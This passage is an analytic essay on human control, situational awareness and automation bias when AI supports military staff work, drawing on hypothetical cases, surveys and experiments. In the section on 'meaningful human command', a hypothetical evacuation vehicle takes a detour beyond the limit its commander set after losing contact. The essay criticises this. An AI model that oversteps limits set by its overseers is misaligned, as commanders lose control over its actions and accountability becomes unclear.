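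Their distinction is also less sharp than it looks. If an enemy uses AI to act faster, a commander who takes an extra hour may lose her chance to act, and nobody on her side chose that deadline. Amoroso and colleagues want states to resist this race, preferably through a treaty. A brigade can deal only with the part of the time shortage that it causes itself. In the fuel example, the two minutes would be induced if the software had the routes ready an hour earlier and nobody showed them to the captain.

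### A summary outlives its purpose

A hypothetical case that begins with no weapon involved is a better test of the argument. Suppose that in March an army escorts a relief convoy through a valley where an armed group operates. The convoy's intelligence officer, who has three days to prepare, asks an AI system to summarise six weeks of reports and list every place the drivers should avoid. She sets it to include any building with even one report of armed men, because a wrong entry would mean a short detour, while a missing one could get people killed. The summary lists a grain warehouse as "used by armed group" based on a single unconfirmed phone call. The convoy goes around it and arrives safely.

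In September another headquarters is looking for the group's supply depots. A second AI system searches the army's files, finds the entry and ranks the warehouse as a probable depot. The entry no longer shows its date, the phone call behind it or the instruction to include doubtful places. A commander has fifteen minutes to decide whether to attack the warehouse, where families who fled the fighting have been sleeping since June.

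The early step shaped the later decision, because without the March summary the commander might never have considered this building. She has full authority to reject the target, but nothing on her screen gives her a reason to. But the case doesn't fit what the argument suggests about time and opacity. The officer in March had plenty of time and understood her summary well. It became opaque later, when the files lost the information that explained it.

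The March officer met every part of the extended requirement. She could check the reports, judge the list, foresee the effect of a mistake and strike out entries. The September commander could not even check whether the central claim was true. The same sentence was under meaningful human control in March but not in September, so an assessor has to examine each use of an output separately.

This problem can arise without AI, since a summary typed by a sergeant could also end up in the wrong file, and the remedy would be much the same. But the September staff might have been able to find the sergeant and ask what "used by armed group" meant. Software also produces far more summaries than a sergeant could, and search tools retrieve them for people who have never heard of the convoy.

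Existing law already requires the September commander to take precautions before attacking. The extended concept adds duties for people far from the attack. Whoever files the March summary should keep its date, sources and inclusion rule attached to each entry, and whoever reuses it for a more serious purpose should treat the reuse as a new decision and check the summary again. The March officer does not have to vet a list of detours as if it were a list of targets. Doing so would have delayed the food without helping anyone in the valley.

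### Where "short of force" ends

The warehouse entry began as a task that did not involve the use of force, and it is hard to say when that changed. Neither the product nor the original purpose is enough to decide, since Maven is used for both kinds of task and the March officer only ever meant to protect drivers. Counting everything that contributes to an attack would be too broad. It would include every task, since even food, fuel and pay help an army to fight.

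Foreseeable use is a more workable test. A task falls short of force if nobody could reasonably expect its output to help someone choose what to attack, or if there is a fresh check between the output and that choice. A forecast of demand for boots clearly falls short of force by this test. The list of dangerous places was a borderline case from the start, because armies routinely use reports about armed groups to plan attacks.

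Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, proposed a narrower scope at a 2023 panel in The Hague (Woodcock, 2023, *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*). A protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to review the legality of new weapons, and Klonowska would extend that review to decision-support software that is critical to targeting. Her proposal would cover the system that ranked the warehouse in September, but probably not the one that summarised the reports in March.

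Any legal definition of the use of force will leave out some grave decisions. Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the same panel that decisions on force carry the greatest risk, but that other decisions in war also have serious consequences for people's lives. For example, if software sends a relief convoy down the wrong road, the drivers may die and a town may go without food.

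### What the public accepts

The public distinguishes between lethal and non-lethal uses, though less sharply than the debate about "killer robots" would suggest. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, report a survey of 9,000 adults that the polling company Ipsos conducted online between late January and early March 2026. It had 1,000 respondents in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). These are the averages for three of the countries:

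| Use of AI | Germany | France | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.33 | 5.39 | 5.08 |
| Recommend safe evacuation routes | 5.10 | 5.08 | 4.94 |
| Control drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.91 | 5.06 | 4.71 |
| Identify possible targets for air strikes | 4.92 | 5.03 | 4.67 |
| Suggest attack options during combat | 4.80 | 4.93 | 4.45 |
| Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention | 4.15 | 4.42 | 3.89 |

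In all nine countries, respondents rated the three non-lethal uses higher on average than the three lethal ones, and they rated the fully autonomous system lowest. But in these three countries, using AI to find targets for air strikes scored almost the same as using it to control drones that jam communications, and ratings dropped sharply only for AI that kills without human intervention.

Respondents' general opinion of AI predicted their answers best. Each additional point on a seven-point scale of AI's perceived benefits to society was associated with 0.45 points more support for the six uses combined, compared with 0.17 points for each additional point of willingness to accept military force. Agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control averaged above 6 out of 7 in Germany, France and the UK. Jungherr and colleagues used this statement and two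 similar ones to measure principled opposition to lethal autonomy. This opposition had almost no association with support for the six uses combined (a standardised coefficient of -0.02, compared with 0.63 for perceived benefits), but it did predict lower support for the fully autonomous system (-0.17). Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in support.

A single survey can't show that opinions about AI cause opinions about military AI, and this one left out countries at war, such as Ukraine. Many people also had no view. Between a fifth and a third of respondents in Germany, France and the UK gave no rating for any particular use, and Jungherr and colleagues filled these gaps statistically for their main models.

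These results show little about how much control people want over staff work, because the questions on decision support didn't specify how well a human could check the output. Jungherr and colleagues also class the search for supply routes as non-lethal, although an air force may bomb those routes. Respondents in all three countries gave this use their highest rating, perhaps without thinking of the bombing.

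### Objections to the extension

One objection is that "meaningful human control" is too vague for law. States can't agree on a definition even for weapons, and extending the term to supply and planning is unlikely to make it more precise. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, note that the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons now prefers "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Klonowska's remarks on the Geneva Conventions suggest a reply. She said negotiators argued over strict rules and open-ended ones such as proportionality, and eventually gave commanders room to adapt to circumstances.

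But vagueness has a drawback. According to Bode, decades of designing and using air defences and similar systems have already made a reduced form of control seem acceptable, without anyone deciding that it should be. The objection therefore succeeds against a treaty that uses the phrase without saying what it requires, but it is much weaker against a standing order that lists what an officer must be able to see, how much time she must have and what she can change.

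Others would limit the concept to targeting. DiNapoli recommends it only there, and Bode writes about control over the use of force. Amoroso and colleagues give humans three roles in weapon systems: to catch failures, to answer for the outcome, and to make sure that a moral agent takes the decision. The third role provides a principled reason for the limit, because many people believe that a machine shouldn't decide who dies even if it makes fewer mistakes than a person would, and hardly anyone believes this about fuel routes. The other two roles matter for fuel routes too, so the concept can be extended, but in a weaker form. A brigade can let a second piece of software check routes if it catches errors better than a tired captain does and someone still answers for the routes. Replacing the person who approves an attack would need a much stronger justification.

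A blanket rule extending meaningful human control beyond weapons would cover low-stakes tasks that do not need it, such as wording an award citation, and an officer who must approve every output will soon stop reading them. Bode suggests different thresholds of risk for different uses, and *AI for Military Decision Making*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which staff may use decision support. Most individual outputs do not need a blanket rule, but small errors add up when software repeats them. One late pallet of batteries is trivial, but the same mistake in ten thousand orders could leave a division without working radios. Commanders should therefore set the level of control by how much harm an error could do across all the cases where it might occur, whether anyone could reverse it, and who else might use the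 output.

The most serious objection is that requiring human control may deprive people of benefits that commanders have a duty to seek. Meerveld and colleagues put it bluntly in the title of a 2023 article, *The Irresponsibility of Not Using AI in the Military*. The ICRC reports the argument that faster and wider analysis could help commanders obey the law and reduce the danger to civilians, and it confirms that the law requires all feasible precautions. If a tool could have revealed the families in the warehouse, a commander who refused to use it might have failed in her duty. The same reasoning applies to tasks that don't involve the use of force. The tool that took only seconds to pass threat warnings to aircrews over Iran would lose most of its value if an officer had to read every report first.

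This objection is a good argument for using AI that works, but someone has to find out whether it works and under what conditions. Human Rights Watch warns that decision support can degrade the judgement it is meant to assist. Davison asked whether faster decisions help protect civilians as well as giving a military advantage, and whether the law might in effect limit their speed. Still, the objection defeats any rule requiring a person to approve every output as it appears. Testing a system and setting its limits in advance takes none of the aircrew's time during the flight, so a commander can usually keep the speed and still have a good deal of control.

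### Command or interaction instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command", which they believe suits all military AI. They borrow from mission command, the Western military practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and letting them work out how. The commander would give a machine her intent and set limits, and the machine would act on its own within them. Hepworth and colleagues argue that constant supervision wastes the advantages of autonomy and fails when an enemy jams the communications link.

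Their fictional example is the evacuation of a wounded soldier. Enemy air defences rule out an aircraft, so the commander uses a driverless vehicle. She picks a partly covered route, prioritises concealment over speed, and instructs the vehicle to send her a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle sends its message, detects that it has lost contact, and takes the detour. The commander receives the message partway through the detour and approves it, and the soldier reaches surgery.

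Hepworth and colleagues see this as "disciplined initiative", the quality expected of a good subordinate under mission command. But the vehicle also exceeded a limit its commander had set, and she had not said what it should do without contact. If it had been ambushed on the detour, investigators would have had to work out whether the 5% was an order or a preference. She could have avoided the ambiguity by adding a sentence to her instructions.

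Most of this model is prior control described in different terms. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene, whereas DiNapoli's definition already accepts limits that people set in advance. Their vocabulary is an advantage because officers already know how to state an intent, set limits and say when a subordinate must report back. Their treatment of accountability is weaker because they want to secure it at the level of the whole unit, whereas the tracing condition requires a single person who can answer for the system. The model also fits some military AI better than others. A vehicle has a mission and can report on it, but the March summary had no mission once the convoy had arrived, and no commander's intent governed its reuse in September.

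Klonowska would move the discussion to human-machine interaction, the study of how people and machines work together. She told the panel in The Hague that the word "control" implies that humans are superior to the machine, that their judgement is separate from its influence, and that control either exists or doesn't. She noted that a user with five hours works with a system very differently from a user with one hour.

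The six dimensions of control are all matters of degree, so her complaint about a yes-or-no test doesn't apply to them. Her complaint about separate judgement is harder to answer, because a planner who has spent months with software that ranks routes by speed may think of speed first even when working without the software. Nobody could say how much of the choice is the planner's own.

Studying interaction is a better way to find out what happens between a person and a system, but it doesn't provide a standard for adequate control, since rubber-stamping is also interaction. Researchers who studied the September headquarters might find that the commander never opened the original report on the warehouse, and that her search tool gave her no way to. They would need some idea of adequate control to say that she should have been able to read it.

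## Situational awareness when AI assembles the picture

The commander who considered attacking the warehouse had full authority to refuse, but she did not know families were sleeping there. She lacked situational awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. AI now selects and arranges much of what commanders see, so it can improve or worsen their awareness.

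### Three levels of awareness

The engineer Mica Endsley set out the standard theory of situational awareness in 1995, and *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) still uses her definition, which has three levels. Perception is noticing the relevant elements of a situation, comprehension is working out what they mean together, and projection is estimating what they will do in the near future. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) illustrates these levels with a military pilot who sees three enemy aircraft close together, infers their objective from their grouping and location, and judges how likely they are to attack.

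Headquarters work has the same levels. Suppose a brigade has to send an ambulance to an infantry company. The watch officer's map shows six vehicles at a farm. She has to work out whether they belong to the company, and then where the company will be when the ambulance arrives in forty minutes.

AI helps perception because software can read far more reports than a staff can. Transportation Command, for example, used it to search diplomatic cables. But an officer can't perceive information in reports that the software has filtered out.

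Software can aid comprehension by connecting reports that arrive at different desks. Schraagen (2024), in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, suggests that such automated analysis could improve battlefield awareness. But the officer may lose sight of the observations behind the conclusion, which she would need to notice a mistake. The conclusion may also be poor. *WGSR-Bench* (2025) compared AI models with people from military academies and strategy gaming on questions about wargames. The best model scored 71.3 on how units related to each other, not far below the human score of 80.1, but only 29.2 on analysing the overall situation, where people scored 85.9. The models are too old for these scores to be a good guide to current ones, but the results show that a system can be fairly good at relating units to each other and still be bad at analysing the overall situation.

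Software can also project future events, for example by calculating when the ambulance will arrive. Predicting what people will do is harder, partly because, as Endsley (2023) argues in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, systems that learn patterns from data lack the causal model they would need to predict an unfamiliar situation. An officer given a calculated arrival time may also forget to ask whether the company plans to move.

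### Awareness of the AI and of the team

Suppose the watch officer's map wrongly shows the company at a farm. The company's position tracker sent its last signal from there at 01:10. At 01:30 the company radioed that it was leaving for a ridge to the north, but a clerk misspelled its name when entering the message. At 01:50 a drone filmed six vehicles from a neighbouring unit at the farm. The software failed to match the misspelled message to the company, combined the tracker data with the drone footage, and left the company's symbol on the farm.

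Endsley distinguishes awareness of the task, of the AI, and of the teamwork between human and AI. The officer's mistake about the task is thinking the company is at the farm. She might have doubted this if she had known the tracker, one of the AI's inputs, had sent nothing for fifty minutes. She also assumes the software checks the radio log, while the people who installed it assumed she would. A better map or a more capable officer would not necessarily fix this failure of teamwork.

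Pilots had this problem with automation decades ago. Slides from 2000 by SA Technologies, a human-factors company, list the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 on its approach to Strasbourg as a possible example. The crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. If so, they didn't know which mode the automation was in.

A staff also has to share awareness. The medical officer doesn't need to know everything the logistics officer knows, but both need to have the same location for the company, and each needs to know whom to ask about the rest. According to *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025), researchers long applied team awareness only to people because ordinary machines had no awareness to share. Newer models of team awareness treat AI agents as team members with their own awareness. A headquarters can use a more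 modest version, in which people know what data the software has and the software receives the updates that people have. In the ambulance case, the radio operator knows that the company has left, but nobody realizes that the software hasn't received that update.

### How the picture goes wrong

Before the brigade had this software, the watch officer moved the markers on the map herself. To do that, she had to read the radio log, so she would probably have seen the message about the ridge. Now the software updates the map, and she monitors it on a screen.

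In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how automation affects people's awareness. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts, and then made it fail. Low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and the loss of awareness depended on how much control the participants had kept. They concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing of information. The experiment is thirty years old and used a much simpler program than today's AI, but its explanation concerns what the person does, so it could apply to any software that takes over the work. A later experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), explored intermediate ways to divide a task between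 person and machine, on the idea that people who keep doing part of it stay more aware.

The software also hid a conflict between its sources. An officer plotting by hand would have had one marker at the farm and another on the ridge, and would have called the company to resolve the contradiction. Data fusion, which merges several sources into one picture, left a single symbol. The ICRC warns that when a system merges several analyses into one output, the user may be left to judge only whether to rely on it. An early error can also pass into every later step. If the software next calculates the ambulance's route, even a correct calculation will lead to the wrong place.

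Summaries remove more of the information needed to judge a report. Endsley argues that answers in natural language hide the clues people usually rely on, including the information's source, its age and whether other data contradict it. She cites a test from early 2023 in which ChatGPT produced false narratives on 80 of 100 topics known for misinformation. Current models differ from the one tested, but if a system writes "Company remains at farm" at 02:00 for the morning briefing, the sentence still looks the same whether it is based on a live signal or a guess.

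When the operations, medical and logistics sections all read the same sentence from one program, each may take the others' agreement as confirmation. When sections kept separate maps, they sometimes disagreed, and someone had to find out why. But separate maps may also lead two sections to send help to different places, which is a good reason for armies to want a common picture. With a common picture, however, agreement within the staff is no longer evidence that the picture is right. A second program would not help much if it used the same tracker and footage.

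### The ironies of automation and of AI

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*. She used "irony" to mean an outcome that is "the direct opposite of what might be expected" (quoted in Human Factors 101, *The Ironies of Automation*, 2020). Engineers automate a task to depend less on people, but the work left to people becomes harder and more important. They need more skill to supervise the machine, yet they lose skill because they no longer do the task. They have less manual work most of the time, but their mental work increases sharply at the critical moment. If the brigade's screen fails during an attack, the watch officer has to locate a dozen companies by hand, which she may not have done for months.

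Endsley's "automation conundrum" is that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to know critical information and be able to take over. More reliable software can still be the better choice. Suppose one mapping program makes a serious error every week and a wary staff catches 95% of them, so between two and three a year get through. If a better program makes one serious error a year and a trusting staff catches only half, one gets through every two years. The better program is the right choice unless its rare errors do much more damage, which they might, because a staff that has stopped checking is also slow to recover.

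Endsley adds five ironies that concern AI in particular:

- AI is still not very intelligent, so people have to handle the unfamiliar situations where it fails.
- The more intelligent and adaptive it is, the less people understand it, partly because its behaviour can change after they have learned how it works.
- The more capable it is, the worse people become at compensating for its failures.
- The more intelligent it is, the more obscure it becomes, so people are less able to recognise its limits and biases or to know when to use it.
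- The more naturally it communicates, the harder it is to tell how far to trust it.

People usually slow down and look for more information when they sense that their awareness is poor, but they often don't sense it. Endsley's review of 37 studies found a very weak correlation between how aware people were and how aware they thought they were. In a survey of Tesla drivers she cites, 46% believed autopilot improved their awareness, and 45% reported increased complacency.

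The first irony is the most dated, since Endsley was writing about the systems of early 2023. The other four predict more trouble as AI improves, so later progress alone neither refutes nor confirms them. Much of her evidence for them comes from cockpits and cars, where a person has seconds to react. A planning staff with a day to work may have time to recover its awareness, if something prompts it to look.

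### Measuring awareness by freezing the simulation

Since people misjudge their own awareness, researchers prefer to test it. The most common objective method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter pauses a simulation without warning, blanks the screens, asks participants what was happening and what will happen next, and compares their answers with the facts. In an alternative, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, people rate the demands on their attention (D), their spare attention (S) and their understanding (U), and the score is U − (D − S). A watch officer who is wrongly certain that the company is at the farm could score well on these ratings but fail the SAGAT question about where it is.

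Two studies from 2025 use this method. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface*, 66 people supervised unmanned ground vehicles in a simulation that paused five times per run for questions on perception, comprehension and projection for each vehicle. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* describes a game in which a person and an AI agent searched for targets and weapons. Each participant answered 48 questions, including some about the two players' locations and health. In a separate quiz, participants had to say what the agent would do in three situations. The quiz measured awareness of the AI separately from awareness of the mission, and a person could easily have one without the other.

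A headquarters can run such tests in an exercise but not in a battle. The questions also reveal what the experimenter thinks is important, so participants may start watching for it.

### Experiments with more transparent agents

If people lose awareness because they can't see what the software is doing, showing them should help. Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory turned this idea into a model of "agent transparency" in 2014, with levels that resemble Endsley's. At the first level, a display shows the agent's goals, status and proposed action. The second level adds its reasons, and the third adds the outcome it expects and how uncertain that is.

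*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) tested this on people playing the operator of several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, the agent recommended a Plan A and offered a Plan B. Each participant did eight missions with each of three displays, and Plan A was wrong in three of the eight. The results below come from Bhaskara, with the top row calculated from the differences she gives.

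| What the display showed | Accepted Plan A when it was right | Rejected Plan A when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The plan only | about 76% | about 55% |
| The plan and the reasons for it | 87% | 67% |
| The plan, the reasons and the uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Uncertainty information made a difference mainly when the agent was wrong, although participants still accepted almost a fifth of the wrong plans. The experiment favoured transparency in one respect, because participants had received the outside information that made Plan A wrong, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence message. When they saw the agent's reasons, they could notice what was missing. The watch officer, by contrast, never read the radio message, so a list of the software's reasons would show her only matching data from a tracker and a drone.

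Mercado and colleagues measured decisions rather than awareness. Of the five transparency studies Bhaskara found, only one, by Selkowitz and colleagues in 2016, used freeze questions. Participants monitored a robot that accompanied a squad through obstacles. They answered questions about the robot's reasoning and future better when the display included predicted outcomes than when it gave only reasons. When the display also showed uncertainty, the advantage was no longer statistically significant. Bhaskara takes this as evidence that too much information can hurt, but she reports no significant difference between the displays with and without uncertainty, so the evidence for harm is weak.

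A convoy experiment by Wright and colleagues, also from 2016, gives a better reason for caution. An agent recommended changes of route, and participants who saw its reason ("Dense Fog") accepted fewer wrong recommendations than those who saw only the recommendation. In a third group, which also saw how old the report was, most of the benefit disappeared. Wright and colleagues thought the extra detail had made the message ambiguous. Knowing the age of the road reports would therefore not help the captain with the fuel trucks much unless she also knew how quickly such reports go out of date.

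These studies mostly don't support critics' claim that explanations add to an operator's workload. Three measured workload with a standard NASA questionnaire, and none found an increase. Response times did not rise in two of the studies, but in an experiment on planning a route for soldiers on foot, people with more information took longer at each checkpoint. None of the studies tested an officer with two minutes and a page of text, and Endsley herself thinks detailed explanations are of limited use when people have to decide in real time. She recommends displays that show the system's state as it changes.

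Critics also worry that explanations make people overconfident. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) found that trust rose with transparency only up to a point, and did not rise further when the display showed uncertainty. Higher trust is harmless if people also reject more bad advice, as they did in Mercado's experiment. But Wright's third group accepted more wrong recommendations than the group with less information, so designers can't assume that people who trust a system more will also reject more of its bad advice.

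### Language models and the missing military evidence

In *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue*, Oveisi and Manjunatha (2026) tracked the eyes of 13 people from Oklahoma State University during a simulated rescue. Each played three rounds of up to 15 minutes, two with guidance from a language model and one without. Victims' health declined as the players searched. In the guided rounds, players could press a key to receive a short instruction and see the victims' health for five seconds.

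With the model, players scored higher and saved more victims per move, but did not save significantly more victims overall. They looked more towards the chat window. Oveisi and Manjunatha report that novices tended to follow the guidance passively, while experts kept scanning the surroundings to check it. But the "experts" were people who did well on tests of attention and visual search, and nobody tested their experience of rescue work. The key also revealed health data that players could not otherwise see, so the model's words may not have caused the improvement. Eye tracking shows where people looked, which is only indirect evidence of what they understood.

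Studies of military personnel are scarcer still. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment that included West Point cadets, notes how little behavioural research exists even on automation bias (accepting a machine's output despite evidence against it) in military settings. In *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations*, Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) worked with four Brazilian Air Force image analysts and built an offline system that searches a manual on identifying radars and antennas and cites the passages it uses. On a ten-question test about the manual, the analysts and the system both scored 8, but the analysts took an average of 26.5 minutes and the system took 7.1. The analysts then wrote a reconnaissance report by hand and rated the mental demand of the task at 6 out of 7.

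These numbers suggest that analysts could use some help, but no analyst has yet worked with the system in the study, and nobody measured awareness. The system got two answers in ten wrong, and the pilot can't show whether an analyst would have noticed the errors or whether the citations would have helped.

The system also turns analysts' comments on bad answers into rules for later answers. In Dantas and colleagues' example, a reviewer asked for numbered lists and got them. If several analysts shared one installation, a comment from the day shift could change the answers on the night shift without anyone there knowing. This is the problem of changing behaviour in Endsley's second irony.

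Language models make the worry about unwarranted confidence more serious. In Mercado's experiment, the information behind the agent's recommendations was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. A language model may invent its reasons, and CSET warns that such models can increase users' acceptance of mistaken advice. The 81% in the table is therefore weak evidence about a staff that gets its explanations from a chatbot. To test that case, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with reasons that are sometimes false.

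## Operator trust, over-reliance and under-use

Even with the most informative display in Mercado's experiment, people accepted some of the agent's wrong plans and rejected some of the right ones. A good display gives people better grounds for a decision, but their decisions also depend on what they expect of the machine and which mistakes their organisation punishes more.

### Trust and reliance

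Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will perform well when the user has something to lose, whereas reliance is the behaviour of acting on its output. Either can occur without the other. A mechanic who thinks a diagnostic program is useless may still follow it because her sergeant has told her to. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, reported a similar mismatch among American officers, who could approve AI that they didn't trust. A survey of trust in AI therefore can't show what people will do with its advice.

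Calibrated trust, despite its name, describes behaviour. It means relying on a system as much as its reliability in the current conditions justifies. People can get this wrong by relying on the system too much or too little.

People with automation bias accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. They may act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), people who stop using an aid often do so because of false alarms.

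Rejecting a machine's correct advice can be as deadly as accepting wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* gives the example of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress.

Careful people can make either error. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who explained over-reliance as a problem of limited attention. People with too much to do tend to skip independent checks of the system's advice. If this is right, even a conscientious officer will accept bad advice once she is busy enough.

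### A program that flags failing vehicles

Suppose a brigade has 1,000 vehicles, and 20 of them will break down next month unless someone repairs them. A maintenance program screens all 1,000, catching 90% of the vehicles that will fail and wrongly flagging 5% of the rest.

| | Will fail | Will not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| No alert | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

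Only 18 of the 67 alerts, or about 27%, are correct. Even a good program can have a rate this low when sound vehicles outnumber failing ones by 49 to 1, because a small error rate among the sound vehicles produces many false alerts.

A workshop that rejected every alert would let all 20 vehicles break down, but accepting every alert as a diagnosis would also be a mistake. Suppose the usual fault is in the gearbox, replacing one takes 20 hours, and a breakdown on the road takes 40 hours more to deal with than the same repair in the workshop. Replacing the gearbox in every flagged vehicle would save 720 hours but waste 980 on sound vehicles. If a two-hour inspection can find the fault, inspecting all 67 flagged vehicles takes 134 hours and saves the same 720. An alert raises the chance of failure from 2% to 27%, which is enough to justify inspecting the gearbox but not replacing it straight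 away.

The workshop also has to decide how far to trust the program when it raises no alert. Relying on it then is much safer than relying on an alert, because 931 of the 933 unflagged vehicles are sound. But if the mechanics drop their routine checks, they will probably miss the two faulty ones.

A single accuracy figure would hide these differences. The program classifies 949 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, or about 95%, while a program that never raised an alert would be 98% accurate. A mechanic who hears the 95% figure might expect 95% of the program's alerts to be right.

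The right amount of reliance also changes with the conditions. Suppose the brigade moves to a desert where 100 of its 1,000 vehicles will fail. If the program's error rates stay the same, it will raise 90 correct alerts and 45 false ones, so two-thirds will be correct. A mechanic who learned to doubt the alerts at home will now doubt them too much. The error rates may also change. CSET warns that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data.

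### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 civilian adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The task, a step towards using force, was to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds for each of ten pictures. After most answers, they received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The survey described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as extensively tested or still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether the recommendation was right.

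The researchers expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to overestimate it, and people who knew a lot to fall somewhere in between. The results roughly fitted this. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. People also switched about 3.5 percentage points more often on harder pictures, and 1.7 points more often when the survey described the AI as extensively tested. More self-confident people switched less often. Participants with a perfect score in five practice rounds switched 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got every practice round wrong.

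These figures measure reliance, not automation bias, because someone who switches to correct advice has used it well. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, barely above chance, which left many with little evidence of their own to weigh against the advice. The study is good evidence that a little knowledge makes people more willing to follow AI, but weaker evidence that it makes them do so against their better judgement.

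*What is Human in Judgment?* comes closer to measuring the bias. It reports results from 236 West Point cadets who did the same task in May 2025, and compares them with 702 of the earlier civilians who were 25 or younger and had some university education. The last three rows of the table cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
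|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The West Point cadets and the civilians reported almost the same trust in AI, yet the civilians followed wrong advice more than twice as often. The difference remained after adjustment for practice scores, background in AI and beliefs about it. West Point's training may be the reason, but the comparison can't establish that, because students who choose the army differ from other students in many ways and the civilians answered three years earlier.

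*What is Human in Judgment?* calls the last row algorithm aversion and concludes that it was much more common than automation bias. The counts make this doubtful. If 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and AI gave the advice in four of the nine conditions, about 524 easier rounds would have had AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI recommended the answer the cadet had already given. Cadets who kept their answer in those rounds were not rejecting the advice. The figures for wrong advice don't have this problem, because cadets had to change their answer to follow it.

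The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for an adviser labelled as well tested, human or AI, as for one still in testing (8.5% and 4.6%). This was sensible given what they knew, but the experiment randomised the accuracy of the advice separately from the label, so the label did not indicate which advice was right. In a headquarters, "extensively tested" is useful to an officer only if the tests covered the job she is doing.

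Both experiments probably underestimate over-reliance in one respect. Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, which *Trusting the Tool* lists as a known way to reduce over-reliance. An officer who opens a screen and finds a recommendation already there doesn't have that protection. The experiments also couldn't detect errors of omission, because participants had no chance to catch a problem the AI had left out.

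### Caution about killing, and less of it elsewhere

Serving soldiers may be less trusting of AI advice than critics of military AI fear. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, a study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel who used a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments. The abstract reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when an attack would cause high collateral damage, and says that explaining the AI's advice reduced the aversion. However, people who reject an attack that would harm many civilians may be reacting to the harm rather than to the AI. The result therefore doesn't show how they would treat AI advice about logistics, such as ordering spare parts.

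In an October 2023 survey reported in *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to rate their trust in imaginary military technologies. He received nearly 100 usable responses. Each officer rated nine randomly assembled systems, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Trust in systems for collecting intelligence, which does not itself involve force, averaged 0.68, an estimated 0.07 above trust in systems for strikes. The highest precision raised trust by 0.11 over moderate precision. Full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with control shared between human and machine, and the highest level of civilian deaths lowered it by 0.31.

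Lushenko presents this as evidence about strategic decisions, but the officers read about Army forces adopting a "new AI-enabled military technology" in a large war. They might have answered differently about a program that advises a headquarters. They also gave only opinions and did not have to act on a machine's advice.

Younger trainees may hold AI to a lower standard of accuracy. In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko describes a follow-up survey of nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission.

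For tasks that don't involve force, better evidence of behaviour comes from outside the military. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI.

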